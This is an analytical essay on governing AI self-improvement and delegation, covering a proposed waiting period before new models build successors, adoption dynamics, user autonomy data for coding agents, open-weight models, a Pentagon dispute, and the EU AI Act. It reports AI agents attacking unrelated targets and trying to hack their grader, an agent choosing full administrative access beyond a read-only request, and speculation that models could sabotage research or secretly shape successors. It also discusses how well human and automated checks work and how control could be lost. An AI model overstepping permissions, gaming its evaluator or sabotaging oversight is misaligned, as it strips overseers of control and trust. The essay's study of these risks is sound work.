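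METR's estimate, published about six weeks later, is evidence against part of this. It concerns the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, so it suggests that delegation has already sped up progress in at least one laboratory, even though the highest level of automation was still at zero. It doesn't show that the loop will close or that progress would then keep accelerating, and Narayanan's distinctions remain as useful on those points.

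Narayanan also argues that self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems are external, a point he and Kapoor made in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The argument is more convincing for deployment than for building. Clinical trials and cautious regulators would slow the use of a better model in medicine, but they don't slow the research that produces the model. The main outside limits on that research are chips, electricity and training time, and the developer is already spending heavily to ease them.

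He thinks the human bottleneck is a good thing, because people can stay in charge without approving every task as long as they are involved at enough points in the process. He concedes that they could lose this control in a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without them. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing used in training, and welcomed OpenAI's statement that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely. In 2025, he and Kapoor had discussed self-improvement very little, because they expected external bottlenecks to keep it from leading to superintelligence. They also thought AI was nowhere near it.

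Narayanan and the people who fear a fast takeoff now agree that using AI inside the laboratory to build better AI is dangerous. They still disagree about whether this would produce a superintelligence, but a company could lose control of its research even if it didn't.

### A wait before a model builds its successor

Dario Amodei, whose company would be among those affected, wants to limit this use by law. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. He was also worried by the July incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them, which would make them a poor choice to judge their successors.

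Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

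The proposal restricts one use of the new model, which is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. During the wait, the company could still sell the model, use it to study diseases or have it test other models for safety. It could also continue its research with the previous model. But an increase in capability triggers the wait, so a regulator would have to assess the model as well as its deployment.

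Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the company will not use a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities during the first 14 days after training. He finds this absurdly inadequate. Even if six more generations separated today's models from extremely dangerous ones, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

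The AI Futures Project likes the idea but thinks the wait is much too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of the wait if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
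| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results from the same group's model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each new model arrives late, which slows work on the next. The delays are still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

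The proposed two-month wait would slow research only modestly at first, but it would have more effect as progress accelerated, which counts in its favour. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A laboratory that always used a two-month-old model would work at 2^(−2/6), or about 79%, of full speed. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same wait would cut the speed to 50%. This increasing effect may be why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The AI Futures Project had suggested a nine-month lag in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which would cut the speed to about 35% in the six-month case.

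Extra months help only if someone uses them well. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing to safety research still takes 2.9 months to halve the danger from a given model. A delay of three and a half to five months would then allow between one and two halvings at best, and Amodei's rule does not require companies to spend the time on safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan fitted the 2.9-month figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the research is much more productive than that, a short delay could reduce the danger a good deal. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary and would prefer to pause now and negotiate an international agreement.

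A rule about use is also harder to enforce than a rule about release. Anyone can see whether a company is selling a model, but an auditor would have to examine the company's internal work to tell whether an engineer was using the model to fix a billing system or to improve the next training run. Some work is hard to classify even with full access. For example, a better way to find a model's mistakes can make the next model both safer and more capable.

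Another reason Lifland and colleagues give for keeping the newest models out of AI research is that a sufficiently capable one might sabotage the work or secretly train its successor to share its aims. It would then have used the authority it was given for research to gain unintended influence over later models. A nine-month lag would postpone this danger by leaving the research to older, less capable models, and would give people longer to examine each new model before it could do either. Fourteen days would be enough for that examination only if people already knew what to look for.

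## Who decides how much power AI is given

A rule that makes a company wait before using its new model assumes that somebody can decide what AI may do and enforce the decision. The view that people grant AI its power assumes this too. But "people" includes developers, customers, employees and governments, who often want different things. Whoever decides may also be unable to refuse AI access without losing too much, or to withdraw it later. A utility that lets the grid copy control its breakers has a real choice if it can afford to keep its human operators. It has less of a choice if cheaper rivals would take its customers. After ten years, it may be unable to take back control because its operators have retired.

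### The boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or future, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

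Scott Alexander replied in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that *AI as Normal Technology* looked at the most cautious organisations, whereas the boldest ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants an AI tool to predict sepsis has to buy it, connect it to its systems and train its staff, so many people have a chance to object. A doctor can skip those steps and ask a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any institution deciding on it.

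Whether the boldest adopter matters more than the average one depends on the harm. Suppose each of 100 utilities has a 2% chance per year of giving an AI control of something it could irreparably damage. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If one reckless deployment is enough to cause a disaster, caution at the other utilities hardly helps. But if the effect depends on how many organisations adopt AI, as economic growth does, the average matters more, and it is still only 2%.

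Bold adopters can also force others to follow. Suppose bold firms' sales grow by a factor of g each year relative to those of cautious firms, but accidents, lawsuits and withdrawn licences cost them a fraction f of their business. After t years,

Bold firms' sales / cautious firms' sales = starting ratio × [g(1 − f)]^t

If bold firms start with 5% of the market, g is 1.3 and they lose no business to accidents, they have half the market after about 11 years. If they lose a quarter of their business to accidents each year, g(1 − f) is 0.975 and their market share slowly falls. Cruise, which lost its licence, shows that f can be large. Alexander gives an example in which f was small. In July 2025, after an untested update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept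 asking it for facts. The argument is therefore strongest where the adopter keeps the savings and somebody else suffers the harm.

The main weakness in Alexander's evidence is that using AI differs from giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that most users in the early surveys used AI infrequently. Alexander answers that hours of use are a poor measure, because an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that this might have happened in the White House, because the new American tariffs resembled what four popular models recommended. The government denied it. If the reports were right, a chatbot with no authority influenced world trade, but only because an official chose to ask it and others approved the result.

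Alexander's forecast depends mostly on the laboratories, the government and the military adopting AI quickly. He is clearly right about the laboratories. In a survey he cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, which makes his claim about the government plausible. Steckler's evidence suggests that armed forces will adopt AI much more slowly, at least with weapons.

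### Many small delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how humanity could lose control even if no one adopts AI recklessly and no AI seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy and reasonably content, and it needs soldiers and officials who are willing to obey. If AI does most of the work, the government can live on taxes from AI companies and neglect its citizens. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions remove much of institutions' reason to respond to people.

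Competition makes it harder for companies to refuse to give AI more power. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a warning from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that companies may prefer to deal with fully automated partners because those partners can complete trades faster. A company that kept a person in every negotiation would then lose business even if that person made better decisions. In the worst case, automated industries could sustain one another without making anything that humans need.

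*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable. If AI seriously damaged an economy or a political system, the damage could also cut off the investment, electricity and chips that further progress requires, and people would have a chance to reconsider. A bigger problem is that people start with votes, property and the law on their side, and could use them before their position weakens. For such a scenario to happen, people would have to fail to use these advantages in time, perhaps because no single delegation to AI stands out as the one to stop.

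There is little direct evidence yet that AI has made any government less responsive. The early step, in which people let AI do more without asking them first, is easier to measure.

### What users let their agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including in Claude Code. In the paper, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

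| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Sessions in which Claude may act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

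Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, so they seem to change how they supervise the agent rather than stop supervising it. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, and shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may all have contributed. In the earlier notation, with t for time,

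dP/dt = (∂P/∂C) × (dC/dt) + (∂P/∂A) × (dA/dt)

AI could gain power even if its capability stopped growing, because people could keep giving it more access and authority. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people decide what AI is allowed to do. It also means pausing the development of better models would not by itself stop AI from gaining power.

Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims. All three companies profit when customers delegate more to AI, so they have an interest in saying this.

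Most delegation was still fairly cautious. Among nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are harder to supervise. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the actions and cover only one developer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures show little about delegation in waterworks or hospitals.

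By summer, much of the human approval in Claude Code had become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users granted 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

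Anthropic then made the automated check the default for individual and team customers. The comparison favours a product Anthropic was promoting, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Still, a person who misses six out of seven dangerous commands is a weak safeguard, so handing the job to software looks sensible. It is also the kind of delegation that worries Kulveit and co-authors, because one AI now checks another and may share its blind spots. For now, users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, but most will probably keep the default, so Anthropic has largely made the decision for them.

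### Fast machines and slow overseers

Companies and governments want advanced AI partly because they expect it to make them more powerful. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent agents would instead absorb the power of whoever built them. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers such control over a superintelligence essentially unattainable.

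Part of Aguirre's argument is that a faster and more strategic opponent would eventually get around any restrictions. But Aguirre also thinks people would lose control even of a well-meaning system because they couldn't keep up with it. If an AI works 50 times as fast as a person and its supervisor is away from five on Friday until nine on Monday, it does 3,200 hours of work in that time, more than a year and a half of a full-time job. The supervisor can then approve the results without understanding them or hold everything up and fall behind competitors.

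The best reply to Aguirre is that people already control organisations they don't fully understand. A regulator can close a bank without following its trades, and a minister can dismiss a general without being able to plan a battle. Drexler's proposal to split work among AI systems with opposing roles applies the same idea to superintelligence. But regulators and ministers keep control partly because banks and generals aren't much better at resisting orders than the state is at enforcing them. Aguirre describes a system that could be much better at resisting, so the reply depends on limiting the system's access or preventing its parts from colluding.

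So far, AI has mostly increased the power of the people who own and use it. This is only weak evidence against Aguirre, whose argument is about much more capable systems. Today's agents do sometimes try to get more authority than a task needs. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked it. A careless human administrator might have made the same mistake, so the choice doesn't show that Claude wanted power, but excessive permissions are dangerous whatever the reason for them.

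### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer by closing their account. It loses this control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then run a copy.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' growing use of Chinese models of this kind. The companies like them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to the committees, Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial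 agreement with one. Alibaba therefore seems to have little say over what Airbnb lets the assistant do.

The committees' Republican chairmen compare the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They point out that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because somebody can download it once, rename it and build it into other products. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports their warning that removing the models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen also say that a model reflects its developer's priorities wherever it runs.

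The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has the model file can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. It can also inspect and retrain the model, which it can't do with a rented American one. But it would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions, and the chairmen note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms.

Downloadable models are a greater problem for the idea that developers can withhold dangerous abilities. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The American developer that reported the comparison competes with Zhipu, but the American standards institute NIST also found that Zhipu's model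 was the most capable downloadable model so far at cyber tasks. The chairmen say that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

On this evidence, withholding the American model delayed wide access to comparable abilities by about five months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but the restriction could not last. Alexander's point about bold adopters is strongest when access is wide, because anyone with enough computing power can then be the boldest adopter. Stix and colleagues' advice to grant only necessary permissions helps only if the person running the model wants to follow it.

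### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer that keeps its weights private can set conditions on how its model is used, but a powerful customer may refuse them. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company said Claude was not ready to be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for such surveillance.

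Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to require contracts that allowed any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. In early March, he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In August, a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation under a narrower law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

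On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under a 2018 law. Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had openly enforced a restriction the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

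Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

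Anthropic could refuse, but it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. Other developers have now seen that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but the Pentagon could still pursue them with a supplier that set fewer conditions.

A democratic argument for the government's position is that voters can remove an administration but not a company's directors. A developer that could veto lawful military operations would also have a lot of power. But the government's control is incomplete too because, as the majority recognised, whoever trains a model keeps some influence over what it does after delivery. That influence is also why Cotra worries about a military that depends on one company's AI.

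### Rules for models and rules for uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both capability and deployment. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has especially strong capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses, including AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems need risk management, records of their operation and effective human oversight, however simple the software is.

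The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The rules for most high-risk uses, including those in critical infrastructure, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest. If the time horizons METR measures kept growing at their recent pace, they would increase more than twentyfold during a 16-month delay.

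The three copies from the beginning show where each set of rules applies, assuming that training exceeded the threshold.

| Copy | Rules for models | Rules for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of a model that nobody has released | Largely outside them, because they mainly cover models on the European market | Outside them |
| Engineer's copy of a released model | Covered | Probably outside them if it only gives general advice |
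| Grid copy of a released model | Covered | Covered if it serves as a safety component |

Rules for models can address a dangerous ability before anyone connects the model to equipment, and they apply to uses that no legislator foresaw. But they don't cover the modest trading program with $10 billion to spend. A fixed computing threshold also becomes less useful as training improves. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth of that in just over two years. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if it notices them. Withdrawing a downloadable model from sale doesn't affect the copies people already have.

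Rules based on how AI is used apply even to a crude program that controls a dam. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Act as one of the limits that should slow AI's spread into dangerous work. But these rules depend largely on the purpose a supplier declares, so they could miss an engineer who gradually stops checking a general-purpose chatbot's advice. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, and it mostly doesn't restrict a laboratory's use of an unreleased model for research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would cover that last gap by limiting use when a model's capability increases.

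The rules for high-risk uses would do little to stop an AI from breaking into a waterworks, since nobody would have deployed it there or declared a purpose for it there. The rules for models could require its developer to test beforehand whether it could do this, but the waterworks would still need its own defences.
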